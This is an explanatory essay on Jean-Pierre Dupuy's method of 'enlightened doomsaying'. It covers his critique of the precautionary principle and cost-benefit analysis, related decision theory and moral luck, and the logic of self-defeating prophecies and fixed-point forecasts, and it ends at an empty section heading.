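# Enlightened doomsaying: Jean-Pierre Dupuy's method for acting on predicted catastrophe

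## What is enlightened doomsaying, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Enlightened doomsaying (in French, *catastrophisme éclairé*) is a method for dealing with disasters that people can foresee but do little to prevent. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy set it out in a 2002 book. He asks people to treat a future catastrophe as already fixed, like a past event, rather than as one possibility among several. They then imagine looking back from after the catastrophe and judge what they are doing now. The aim is to avert the catastrophe. Dupuy reasons that people will make the effort only if they believe in the disaster, and that they do not believe in it if they regard the future in which it happens as unreal.

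Dupuy, born in 1941, came to philosophy from mathematics and engineering. He trained at two of France's elite technical schools, the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines. He founded the École Polytechnique's philosophy research group in 1982, according to Stanford University's *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*. For decades he has also taught one quarter a year at Stanford. The journal Inference lists him as chair of the ethics committee of France's nuclear safety authority, so his interest in disaster is also practical.

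Dupuy developed the logic of enlightened doomsaying before he turned to catastrophe. In 1992 he published "Two Temporalities, Two Rationalities", a paper on Newcomb's problem, the thought experiment in which a near-perfect predictor has already acted on its prediction of your choice. In 2000, in *Philosophical Studies*, he proposed a new concept of equilibrium for the social sciences, which he called projected equilibrium. Neither paper's title mentions catastrophe. In his Stanford profile, Dupuy dates his work on that subject from 2001 and lists threats including nuclear war, climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, financial meltdown and human genome editing.

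*Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* appeared the next year, with the subtitle *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("When the impossible is certain"). Delannoy's review in the French futures journal *Futuribles*, *Tenir l'impossible pour certain*, presented it as a book to rouse people from self-satisfied lethargy. The English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, came out twenty years later, in 2022. According to Childs (2025), in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, the book's first two parts criticize how experts and economists talk about disaster, and the third presents Dupuy's remedy, a theory of time.

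### Knowing without believing

In a paper for a conference at Stanford in April 2005, Dupuy argued that societies fail to prevent disasters their own experts have described because of "the impossibility of believing that the worst is going to occur". He rejects the common explanation that governments wait because the science is unsettled, and calls uncertainty at most an alibi. The precautionary principle takes that common explanation for granted. It holds that lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave harm, and so tries to stop people using uncertainty as an excuse.

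Dupuy's main example is climate change. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he points out that scientists had been publicising global warming and its consequences for more than a quarter of a century, to little effect. They could predict only that warming by 2100 would be somewhere between two and six degrees Celsius. About half of that range, he says, comes from not knowing how far people will cut their emissions. That half is not a sensible reason for people to do nothing, since it is uncertainty about what they themselves will do.

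The slogan that people "do not believe what they know" sounds contradictory, because philosophers usually treat belief as part of knowledge. Dupuy's remark that a prophet's words, however well founded, fail to enter the listeners' system of beliefs makes his meaning clearer. A person can state the forecast and defend the evidence for it, yet plan the next thirty years as if nobody had made it. Dupuy gives two explanations. The first comes from Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform, and quoted an old German adage: "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist." The second comes from an English researcher, unnamed in the Stanford paper, who found that communities tend to recognise a risk to the extent that they think solutions exist. If the only solution is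 to give up what people have learned to call progress, they conclude that there is no danger.

These illustrations do not rule out another explanation for inaction. Somebody may fully believe a climate forecast and still do nothing, because one household's or one country's restraint changes so little. Stronger belief would not obviously solve that incentive problem. Dupuy's diagnosis looks most plausible where a disaster is unprecedented and people seem to find it unthinkable.

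Dupuy's best example is the outbreak of the First World War. The philosopher Henri Bergson recorded what he felt on 4 August 1914, when he learned that Germany had declared war on France. Until that day, he wrote, war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". He had good reason to expect it but could not take it seriously. Once it came, he was struck most by how little fuss there was. The war seemed almost ordinary, and he felt a kind of admiration for how easily something so enormous had passed from the abstract to the concrete.

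Dupuy finds the same pattern in September 11, 2001. People said afterwards that the worst horror had now become possible. By common sense, an attack that happened must have been possible all along, but Dupuy takes the phrase seriously. He borrows Bergson's idea that an artist creates the possibility of a work along with the work itself, and says the terrorists likewise created the possible at the same time as the real. The horror also faded fast. Dupuy notes that less than a month after the towers fell, the American authorities had to remind their citizens how grave the event had been.

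One can accept the psychology of Bergson's remark without accepting Dupuy's philosophy, since the remark is one man's recollection of his state of mind and fits the plain view that the war was possible all along and he failed to feel it. Dupuy thinks this failure has a philosophical cause. People believe they are free to act otherwise, and they infer that the future is not real yet, so statements about what free agents will do tomorrow are neither true nor false. A future that is not real gives them nothing to fear. Dupuy calls the inference a fallacy, though he concedes that proving this would take hard philosophical work. His alternative is what he calls projected time, in which the future is fixed and forms a loop with the past that anticipates it. His method depends on the cause being philosophical, because if disbelief were only a quirk of psychology, vivid films and good teachers might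 be enough to overcome it.

### Jonas's difficulty

The moral half of the problem comes from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics dealt with people near at hand. Rules such as "love thy neighbour", "keep your word" and "treat others as ends" assume that the agent and the person affected live at the same time, and that a decent person with ordinary sense knows enough to act well. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared generations later. But the effects of modern technology spread over the planet and accumulate, many of them irreversibly, and each round of change creates a situation without precedent, so experience is a poor guide. Knowing the consequences of what we do therefore becomes a primary duty, yet the knowledge that lets people predict lags behind the knowledge that lets them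 act.

Dupuy restates this as a contradiction. When the stakes are this high, people must judge their choices by the consequences, so they must foresee them. But the complexity of what they set in motion makes foresight impossible, and nobody can have a duty to do what cannot be done. He concludes that people in a technological age have a pressing obligation that they cannot fulfil.

Jonas's own version is a little softer and arguably more defensible. People can have a duty to foresee as much as possible even though nobody can foresee everything, and Jonas made admitting ignorance part of the new ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he also gave a rule for acting under that ignorance, which is to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He based the rule on the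 axiom that no one may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole, not on a belief that the bad forecast is more likely to be right. Wrongly heeding the bad forecast means giving up an improvement, but wrongly trusting the good one could mean losing everything, with nobody left to correct the mistake.

Jonas also thought fear could teach people what they value, an idea he called the "heuristics of fear". People recognise an evil sooner than they can define a good, so imagining what might destroy humanity shows them what they value in it. A person threatened with violent death feels fear without being taught to, but hardly anyone fears for people who will live three centuries from now. Jonas thought people had a duty to cultivate this fear deliberately.

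Dupuy accepts much of this, including Jonas's conviction that ethics needs a metaphysical foundation and that the future must become the main object of moral concern. He disagrees with Jonas about what could move people to act. Jonas's rule settles which forecast to follow for people who already heed forecasts, but a government could adopt it as policy without believing the bad forecast. Dupuy also doesn't expect much from teaching people to feel for their descendants, because he doubts that anyone will ever take a personal interest in people who do not yet exist. For him, the duty instead concerns the fate of humanity, "which is to say" ourselves, here and now. He argues that if we bring human history to an end, all of it loses its meaning, including everything people have already built and cared about.

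### Noah in sackcloth

To illustrate how someone might get that across, Dupuy turns to Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jewish philosopher who studied at Marburg alongside Jonas and Hannah Arendt, whom he later married. Anders retold the story of the flood several times. The version Dupuy uses goes back to the first chapter of Anders's *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (1972).

In this telling, Noah has spent years announcing a catastrophe that has never come, and he is tired of not being taken seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which custom allows only to a man mourning a beloved child or his wife, and walks back into the city. He means to exploit his neighbours' curiosity, spite and superstition. A small crowd gathers and asks whether somebody has died. Noah replies that many have died, and that they are the dead. The crowd laughs and asks when this catastrophe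 took place, and he answers, "Tomorrow."

Noah explains himself to the confused crowd. "The day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been," he says, and by then no one will be left to remember anything, and there will be no difference between the dead and those who mourn them. He has come to reverse time and mourn tomorrow's dead today, because later it will be too late. Then he goes home, takes off the sackcloth, washes the ashes from his face and goes to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false." A roofer joins them, saying that it is raining over the mountains and that he also wants to help make the prophecy false.

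Noah tells his neighbours nothing new about the flood that evening, but he changes the tense. For years he had said that it was going to happen, and they could treat it as only a possibility. Now he speaks in the future perfect, of a flood that will have happened, and behaves like someone in mourning. For a moment, his listeners see their own deaths as already past. Dupuy describes this as a loop in time, in which people in the present receive a message from a future they will themselves produce, and act on it.

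Two details complicate the parable as a model. First, the ark does not stop the flood. It is already raining over the mountains, and the carpenter hopes to falsify Noah's claim that they are all dead. The story is therefore a better fit for disasters people can survive by preparing than for those they have to prevent. Second, Noah takes off his costume and goes straight to work, like a man who never thought the deaths were settled. A sceptic could call the whole performance a trick played on superstitious people for their own good. Dupuy needs it to be more than that, because a method that depends on its audience not knowing it is a method will fail with anyone who has read his book. This is why he works to develop a theory of time on which Noah could mean his words literally.

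### What the method is not

An ordinary warning is conditional. Dupuy's example is the radio traffic report, which broadcasters put out partly so that drivers will avoid the road they describe as jammed. He says such a report describes only what the future would have been had nobody reacted. It is still a good warning if the jam never forms. Noah instead makes an unconditional claim about the actual future, telling the people in front of him that they are dead in it.

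That can sound like resignation, but Dupuy describes his view as a third position beyond the "fruitless opposition" of fatalism and complacency. The fatalist holds that the flood will come whatever anyone does, so building an ark is pointless. In Dupuy's picture the future is fixed, but people's actions produce it, including the actions they take because they foresee it. Treating the disaster as fate is supposed to make people act, as the carpenter does when he comes to Noah's door.

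Pessimism is different again, because a pessimist is estimating how likely disaster is. Dupuy likes to cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humankind no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Better evidence should change an estimate like that, and a person can hold it without acting on it, which Jonas called "idle pessimism". Enlightened doomsaying is a stance people take for a purpose, and someone who thought disaster fairly unlikely could still have reason to adopt it if the disaster were bad enough.

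If the method works, people believe in the catastrophe and act, it never comes, and the doomsayer looks like a fool. Dupuy remarks that he would have fared no better had the catastrophe come, since people do not thank a prophet who turns out to be right, and some accuse him of having caused the calamity. Jonas had already argued that prophets of doom speak in order to avert what they prophesy, so it would be grossly unjust to mock them afterwards because things did not turn out so badly: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

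That seems right as a defence of the alarmist's reputation, but it does not solve Dupuy's logical problem, because Jonas concedes that the alarmist was wrong. Someone who issues a conditional warning can accept this, since they presented the disaster only as a possibility. Dupuy has told people that the catastrophe is as fixed in the future as August 1914 is in the past. If they avert it, it was never in the future, and the belief that saved them seems to have been false.

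## Why does Dupuy reject the precautionary principle and cost-benefit analysis?

Dupuy resorts to an awkward method because he thinks the ordinary ways of dealing with possible disasters fail, namely cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle. He argues that the precautionary principle usually reduces to cost-benefit analysis.

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a measure with the harm it would prevent, weighted by the probability of that harm. Suppose a sea wall costs 15 million euros and would stop a flood that does 100 million euros of damage. If the chance of that flood during the wall's lifetime is 20 percent, the wall saves 20 million on average and is worth building, but at 10 percent it saves only 10 million and is not. The method therefore needs a reliable probability, which nobody has for many of the disasters that worry Dupuy.

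Lawmakers adopted the precautionary principle for such cases. In his Stanford paper, Dupuy quotes a definition from a French statute, the Barnier law of February 1995. Under this definition, a lack of certainty "given the current state of scientific and technological knowledge" is no reason to delay "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible environmental damage, provided they come "at an economically acceptable cost". Dupuy mistakenly credits the definition to the Maastricht treaty of 1992, which founded the European Union. The treaty sentence, reprinted in SEHN's *Government Positions*, only names the principle as a basis of European environmental policy. Dupuy had credited the definition correctly in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003).

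The mix-up matters because official wordings differ, and a flaw in the French statute need not be a flaw in the others. The legal scholar Prieur treats Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration as the most widely accepted text. It covers "serious or irreversible" damage, whereas the French statute requires both. France's Environment Charter, which has had constitutional force since 2005, has no clause about acceptable cost. It requires public authorities to assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures (Assemblée nationale, 2010). According to Henry and Henry (2003), in *Etat de la connaissance scientifique et mobilisation du principe de précaution*, the versions share the idea that decision-makers should not wait for the science to settle.

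Dupuy begins with a few brief objections to the French wording of the precautionary principle. If nobody knows how large the damage will be, nobody can say what measure is proportionate to it or what adequate prevention would cost. And if the cost turns out to be "unacceptable", the text gives no basis for choosing between the economy and preventing the catastrophe. Dupuy drops these objections as too easy. They are good objections, though the last applies only to wordings with a cost clause.

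### From uncertainty back to calculation

In 2000 Philippe Kourilsky, a biologist, and Geneviève Viney, a lawyer, reported on the precautionary principle to the French prime minister. They assigned prevention to "known" risks and precaution to "potential" ones. Dupuy thinks "potential" is the wrong word, because a known risk also may or may not happen. They meant conjectural risks, where nobody is sure the danger exists.

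He recognises here a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew separately in 1921. People face risk when they can estimate an event's probability from observed frequencies, as an insurer can with decades of fire records, and uncertainty when they can't. Defenders of the precautionary principle rely on a similar distinction. *Précaution et progrès scientifique* (2010), for instance, distinguishes precaution from prevention by the presence of scientific uncertainty.

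Dupuy argues that decision theory got rid of the distinction in the 1950s. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, one can describe that person as assigning a probability to every event, whether or not anyone has observed a frequency. This probability is subjective and summarises how the person would bet. Suppose the engineers planning the sea wall say that the chance of a flood could be 1 percent or 20 percent, but have no idea which. Someone who finds the two equally likely averages them to 10.5 percent, expects a loss of 10.5 million euros, and declines to pay 15 million for the wall. The calculation would be the same if hydrologists had measured the chance at exactly 10.5 percent, so precaution is just prevention with a guessed probability. Dupuy says that in practice applying the precautionary principle amounts to little more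 than a glorified cost-benefit analysis, and that a risk economist "cannot see" any essential difference between the two.

This is a fair account of Savage but a poor one of later economics. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with fifty red and fifty black balls and the other with a hundred red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability fits that preference, because red and black would each have to be less likely than a half in the unknown urn.

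Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory around such preferences in 1989, thirteen years before Dupuy's book. In their maxmin expected utility, a person holds a whole set C of probability distributions. The value of an option f is

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

where u measures how much the person values each outcome and E_p is the average under distribution p. In words, the person works out the expected value of an option under every distribution in the set, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. To get there, Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence condition behind the single-probability theory and added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that someone indifferent between two gambles never objects to blending them.

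Without the sea wall, the worst expected loss is 20 million, from the 20 percent estimate. The wall costs 15 million whatever happens, so this person builds it. If the same person knew from good measurements that the chance was 10.5 percent, the expected loss would be 10.5 million, and they wouldn't build it. Known and unknown probabilities therefore lead to different decisions for a principled reason, so the claim that formal decision theory must merge precaution with prevention is false.

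Dupuy could answer that this is still calculation, and he would be right. The theory also doesn't settle who chooses the set of probabilities. If the engineers admit every probability from zero to one, the person will pay almost 100 million for the wall. Any rule that takes unproven dangers seriously has the same difficulty. Dupuy (2010) mocks it in *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution ?*, where he points out that nobody has established that God is not a bloodthirsty tiger, so prudence seems to require keeping the hypothesis open. He says institutions expect to be overwhelmed by such hypotheses, so they apply the principle only where the risk already has scientific backing, which defeats its purpose.

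The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers the tiger objection without using probabilities. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) he recommends the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when three conditions adapted from John Rawls hold. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they cannot accept. He adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which rules out the tiger. This answer depends heavily on the word "realistic", which brings back a rough judgement of likelihood. The second condition is also hard to meet when the gains at stake are something like a poor country's economic growth. But where the conditions do hold, this precautionary principle is clearly different from cost-benefit analysis.

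Dupuy has another objection to calculation, which these theories do not address. In *Les rêves de la raison* (2004), his preface to a collection on precaution, he accepts that precaution is worth thinking about but objects to making it a rule for calculating consequences. He argues that a risk requires a possible harm that is clearly bad, some degree of likelihood, and a population whose losses can be added up. His example is nanotechnology, which the US National Science Foundation expected to bring about a change of civilisation. Nobody can say whether such a change would be good or bad, let alone sum its value over a population. The French research ministry nonetheless issued a brochure inviting readers to weigh the risks of nanotechnology against its "immense" benefits, expecting them to conclude that the benefits were greater. Dupuy says that since nobody could do this weighing, the ministry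 had assumed its answer.

This seems right, and it also counts against maxmin and maximin, because both need someone to rank the outcomes first. But it gives little support to enlightened doomsaying, because a change that nobody can call good or bad isn't yet a catastrophe, and a doomsayer also has to know which outcome to dread.

### Uncertainty that research cannot remove

Dupuy's first formal objection is that the drafters of the precautionary principle mistook the kind of uncertainty people face. Savage treated all uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it depends on what a particular person happens to know. Dupuy argues that some of it is objective. His first example is a die, whose fall physicists regard as deterministic but so sensitive to its starting conditions that only someone with infinite powers of calculation could predict it. More research won't give people those powers, so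 for them the uncertainty is as good as objective. He says the new threats are worse because each is a singular event, unlike one throw of a die among many.

He gives three reasons for thinking so. The first is that ecosystems absorb abuse up to a threshold and then flip abruptly into a different state, with warning signs appearing only when it is too late. Far from the threshold, cost-benefit analysis is useless because there seem to be no costs to count. Near it, the analysis is meaningless because people must never cross it. The 2003 French version adds that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

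An economist needn't accept the first half of this argument. If another unit of pollution brings in one million euros and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a collapse that costs ten billion, the expected loss is ten million, so the extra unit already fails the cost-benefit test, long before any alarm. The analysis fails only if the analyst leaves out the threshold. Dupuy can fairly object that the one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, but that is an argument for using a range of probabilities, or for Gardiner's rule. "Not at any cost" is itself a precautionary principle, and a stricter one than French law has ever contained.

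His second reason concerns technical systems, where small early advantages grow. A technology that gets slightly ahead attracts investment, which puts it further ahead, until abandoning it seems impossible and its path seems inevitable to the people involved. Nobody could have predicted that path at the start, which is a good reason to keep early choices reversible. The economist Olivier Godard similarly argues in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (2006) that the precautionary principle calls for earlier action, balanced by the requirement that measures be provisional and proportionate.

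The third reason is logical. Nobody can predict a state of affairs that depends on future knowledge, because they would need to have that knowledge now, and then it wouldn't be future knowledge. In Dupuy's example, if everyone knew that a financial bubble would burst in June, they would sell today and it would burst today. The argument is sound, but it rules out only a public forecast of the date. People can still know that the bubble will burst, and Dupuy himself wrote after the 2008 crisis that nobody should have been surprised at being surprised.

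Dupuy objects to the precautionary principle's phrase "given the current state of scientific and technological knowledge." It suggests that more research will remove the uncertainty, when learning more sometimes uncovers complexities and leaves the decision-maker less certain. It also presupposes that people know they are uncertain. He compares unnoticed ignorance to the eye's blind spot, where people don't see that they don't see. An authority that doesn't know it is ignorant can't tell whether the principle applies.

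The point about research reads too much into the precautionary principle. The advice not to wait for certainty is just as good, and arguably better, when certainty will never arrive. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model that scientists have shown to predict the matter in question reliably. On that definition, it makes no difference whether the model is missing because nobody has done the work or because nobody could. The blind spot is a real limit, but it limits everyone, including Dupuy, since Noah can't mourn the victims of a flood he has never thought of.

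By 2010 Dupuy had a better version of the charge. The principle's "original sin", he wrote in the *Annales des Mines*, was to justify a new kind of prudence by what people do or don't know, when the justification lies in the enormity of the stakes. He drew on the mathematics of extreme events. Under the bell curve, very large events are so rare that planners can ignore them. Floods, cyclones and market crashes often follow fractal distributions instead, in which the average of all the values above any given value is a constant multiple of that value. Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician of fractals, illustrated this with a sailor crossing a body of water in thick fog, in a region with ponds, lakes and oceans. The longer he sails without seeing the far shore, the more reason he has to think he is on an ocean, so he is most confident that the shore is distant just before he reaches it. Dupuy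 concludes that people should be most on guard when they have the best reasons for optimism.

The parable also supports cost-benefit analysis. Dupuy explains that the weight of a random event is its size multiplied by its probability, so under a fractal distribution rare disasters weigh heavily in what people should expect. This is cost-benefit reasoning with the right probability distribution. Official versions of the precautionary principle also reflect the stakes, since they cover only serious, grave or irreversible damage.

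### The drunk driver and the painter

Dupuy also argues that anyone who reasons about disaster in probabilities misses something about moral judgement. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black and one third are white, one should always bet that the next ball will be black. The bet is still right if a white ball comes out, and no later information can change that.

Suppose a man drinks too much at a party, drives home in the rain, brakes late at a red light and skids over the pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child there, the law and other people will judge him far more harshly than if the crossing had been empty, though his conduct was the same. Dupuy adds a variant in which the driver is sober and blameless, and says the outcome still affects how others see him and how he sees himself. Philosophers call this moral luck. Bernard Williams, who named the idea, imagined a painter called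 Gauguin who leaves his wife and children for Tahiti in the hope of painting masterpieces. Williams argued that only success could justify him, and success depends partly on luck.

Dupuy thinks humanity is in Gauguin's position. It has chosen a path of technological development that may end in disaster, and that choice can only be judged afterwards. But people can know now that the judgement will come, and can act so that their descendants never have to say "too late". Greenpeace made the same appeal at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, with giant posters that showed heads of government aged by ten years and apologising for having done nothing.

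Dupuy (2010) admits in *Penser les événements extrêmes* that the concept of moral luck has a bad name. At Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem, his lawyer said Eichmann had committed the sort of crimes that earn decorations for the winners and the gallows for the losers. Dupuy limits moral luck to cases where uncertainty is very great, probabilities cannot be determined and nobody can rule out catastrophe.

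Even within those limits the charge is weak, for two reasons. First, many philosophers deny that luck changes blame at all. On their view the two drunk drivers are equally culpable, and the child's death only makes the recklessness impossible to overlook. Second, and more importantly, a verdict reached after the event can't guide the choice that led to it. The sober driver, for example, may be haunted for life, but he had no reason to drive differently. The prospect of the verdict can guide people, but decision theorists have a way of handling that. In 1951 Savage himself proposed choosing the option that minimises the largest regret one might feel later. Anticipated regret about an irreversible loss is also an ordinary motive for precaution.

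The contrast with the urn is also a bit unfair, because Dupuy's bettor loses little by being wrong. If a wrong bet on black killed a child and a wrong bet on white cost a euro, any sensible cost-benefit analyst would bet on white. So the urn and the crossing differ partly in their stakes, which the analyst can take into account beforehand. If some of the difference can be judged only in hindsight, no rule for choosing in advance can account for it, including enlightened doomsaying.

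### Is uncertainty the obstacle?

Dupuy's most important charge, in his view, is that defenders of the precautionary principle blame scientific uncertainty for inaction when the obstacle is disbelief. Before anyone had heard of precaution, he says, governments waited for a catastrophe to happen and then acted, rather than practising careful prevention.

That history is too sweeping. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists still disagreed about how much of the damage those chemicals caused. The counterexample is only partial, because researchers had reported the hole over Antarctica two years earlier, and a visible hole may have prompted governments to act when forecasts could not.

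The drafters of the precautionary principle were less naive than Dupuy suggests. In the French text of the Rio Declaration, which Prieur quotes, lack of full certainty must not serve as a *pretext* for delay. Dupuy calls uncertainty an alibi, which is nearly the same diagnosis. He can reply that removing an excuse for delay doesn't give anyone a reason to act.

A legal duty, however, can make people guard against disasters they don't believe will happen. Few restaurant owners believe their kitchen will burn down, but they install extinguishers because inspectors check. Since 2005 French authorities have had a constitutional duty to assess grave environmental risks and take provisional measures, whatever individual officials believe. But somebody has to care enough to pass such laws and enforce them. Sainteny (2020), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, argues that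 authorities rarely apply the French version. The disbelief Dupuy describes could explain this, but Sainteny also finds the wording restrictive, which would produce the same result even if officials believed every forecast.

Some of Dupuy's objections apply more widely than others. His objections to the cost clause and to letting precaution turn back into cost-benefit analysis hold against the Barnier law and a habit of applying it, but not against Gardiner's version of the principle. His objection about the kind of uncertainty fails against precaution generally, and moral luck is no more a problem for precaution than for any other rule. His point about disbelief identifies a gap in every version of the principle, since none explains how people come to take a forecast seriously enough to adopt the rule in the first place. Whether Dupuy's method fills that gap is a separate question.

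Godard thinks Dupuy's alternative makes things worse. He argues that the precautionary principle has rightly kept its distance from catastrophism, and that the forms of catastrophism he examines, including those of Jonas and Dupuy, are inconsistent. He also warns that experts fall into catastrophism involuntarily when they look only at possible damage and give equal weight to every unrefuted hypothesis. In *Charte de l'environnement*, Godard defends measures that authorities can revise as knowledge grows, and it is hard to see how they could revise their response to a catastrophe they regard as fixed.

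Dupuy anticipated part of this in 2003. He wrote that his method is to reason as if conceiving of a catastrophe as possible meant thinking that it will necessarily happen. He insisted that this does not justify treating every fear as a certainty, and that it should make people stricter about what they call possible. That is a sensible reply to the bloodthirsty tiger example. But people would still need a way to decide which catastrophes pass the stricter test before they start believing in them, and for that they would have to go back to evidence, likelihood and the size of the stakes, much as Gardiner's cautious decision-makers do.

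## When does a prediction of disaster defeat itself?

Dupuy's method relies on a prediction that changes its own outcome. Social scientists had studied such predictions long before him and had worked out when they can still come true.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In a footnote he described the reverse case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. This is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. Predicting the return of Halley's comet has neither effect, because the prediction doesn't alter the comet's orbit.

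Both definitions involve a claim about what would have happened without the prediction. Merton's bank would have survived without the rumour. Likewise, a failed prophecy of disaster defeated itself only if the disaster would have come had nobody prophesied it; otherwise, the prophecy was just wrong.

A prediction of disaster can also bring the disaster about. In another of Merton's examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each arms against the other, and the arming helps to cause the war. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the economist Palacio-Vera (2023) attributes the difference to how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think everyone else will take. "Trackers" do the same as everyone else, like depositors in a bank run.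 When a shared resource needs protecting, hermits help only if it is in danger, while trackers help only if most people do. So a doomsayer who announces that everyone will go on polluting may persuade the hermits to stop and the trackers to carry on.

### Jonah and the killer judge

In the Bible, God sends the prophet Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. Jonah flees at first but later delivers the message. The people fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a paper comparing Dupuy with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Dupuy thinks Jonah fled because he foresaw that the city would be spared and didn't want to be a false prophet.

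Jonah may not have been a false prophet, even though Nineveh was spared. The king of Nineveh orders the fast because God might still relent, so he treats Jonah's announcement as a threat he can do something about. In the Book of Jeremiah, God says he will relent whenever a nation he has threatened turns from evil. On this reading, Jonah gave a warning and left out the condition. Dupuy wants a prophecy that has no hidden condition, helps to avert the doom and still remains true, which is harder to obtain.

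The same difficulty arises with Dupuy's "killer judge", who kills people because they are fated to commit crimes. Killing them prevents the crimes, so the judge makes the prediction false by acting on it. In Voltaire's *Zadig* (1748), a hermit drowns a boy of fourteen, then reveals himself as an angel and explains that the boy would have murdered his aunt within a year. Zadig asks whether it would not have been better to make the boy virtuous. The angel replies that somebody would then have murdered the boy, along with his future wife and son. The angel knows what would happen under several alternatives and has prevented one of them, so his claim about the aunt is conditional, like a warning, and involves no paradox. A paradox arises only if the murder was truly fated, because the boy then could not have drowned first.

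In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), police arrest people for murders that three mutants have foreseen, and the police chief, Anderton, admits that the prisoners are in a sense innocent. Then a report names Anderton as the future killer of a man he has never met. One mutant has foreseen the murder, another that Anderton will read about it and change his mind, and the last that he will learn of the victim's plans against the police and kill him after all, which he does. Unlike ordinary suspects, Anderton sees the reports about himself, and the only one that comes true is the one that takes into account his reactions to the others.

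### Forecasts that survive publication

A prediction that remains true after everyone has reacted to it is a fixed point. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not hope to find one, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that formal answers came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog.

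Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. Suppose a forecaster publicly announces that a town has a probability p of flooding this winter. People react, and the true risk becomes R(p). The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that such a p must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the risk jump.

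The proof for a single probability uses the gap R(p) − p. When p is 0, the gap is zero or more, because a risk can't be negative. When p is 1, the gap is zero or less, because a risk can't exceed 1. Since the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for some p, and a forecast of that p is right. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the economists needed Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is more general. Votes come in whole numbers, so Simon's assumption of continuity is an idealisation, but the steps are tiny in a large electorate.

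Suppose the true risk of a flood in the town is 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the risk the forecaster announces. If he announces no danger, nobody prepares and the risk is 90 percent. If he announces certain disaster, people work so hard on the flood defences that the risk falls to 10 percent. If he announces 90 percent, which was accurate before he spoke, the risk falls to 18 percent. His announcement stays true only if p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5.

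An announcement of certain disaster is correct only if it doesn't reduce the risk at all, so a doomsayer who is both certain and effective has to be wrong. A forecaster may also be able to make the town safer by exaggerating than by announcing the correct forecast. If he correctly announces a 50 percent chance of flooding, the town's risk is 50 percent, but an exaggerated forecast could have cut it to 10 percent.

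The forecaster also needs to know R, which Palacio-Vera considers demanding because it includes how far people will believe the forecast. If the townspeople react only half as strongly, the risk becomes 0.9 − 0.4p, and the correct forecast rises from 50 to about 64 percent. Disbelief, the obstacle that most worries Dupuy, therefore changes which forecast is correct. In other settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

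The situation is worse if the forecaster may say only "flood" or "no flood". Suppose that when he says "flood", people protect the town completely, and when he says "no flood", they do nothing and the town floods. Either forecast will be false, however much he knows. This is Jonah's position, and it is the simplest case in which a prediction of disaster has to defeat itself.

Allowing probabilities removes the problem only if people's reactions are gradual, and official reactions often aren't. Suppose the town evacuates and closes its floodgates when the forecast risk of a deadly flood is 50 percent or more, and otherwise does nothing. The actual risk is 10 percent if the town acts and 90 percent if it doesn't. Every forecast below 50 percent is then too low and every forecast of 50 percent or more is too high, so there is no longer a fixed point.

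### Learning from the reaction

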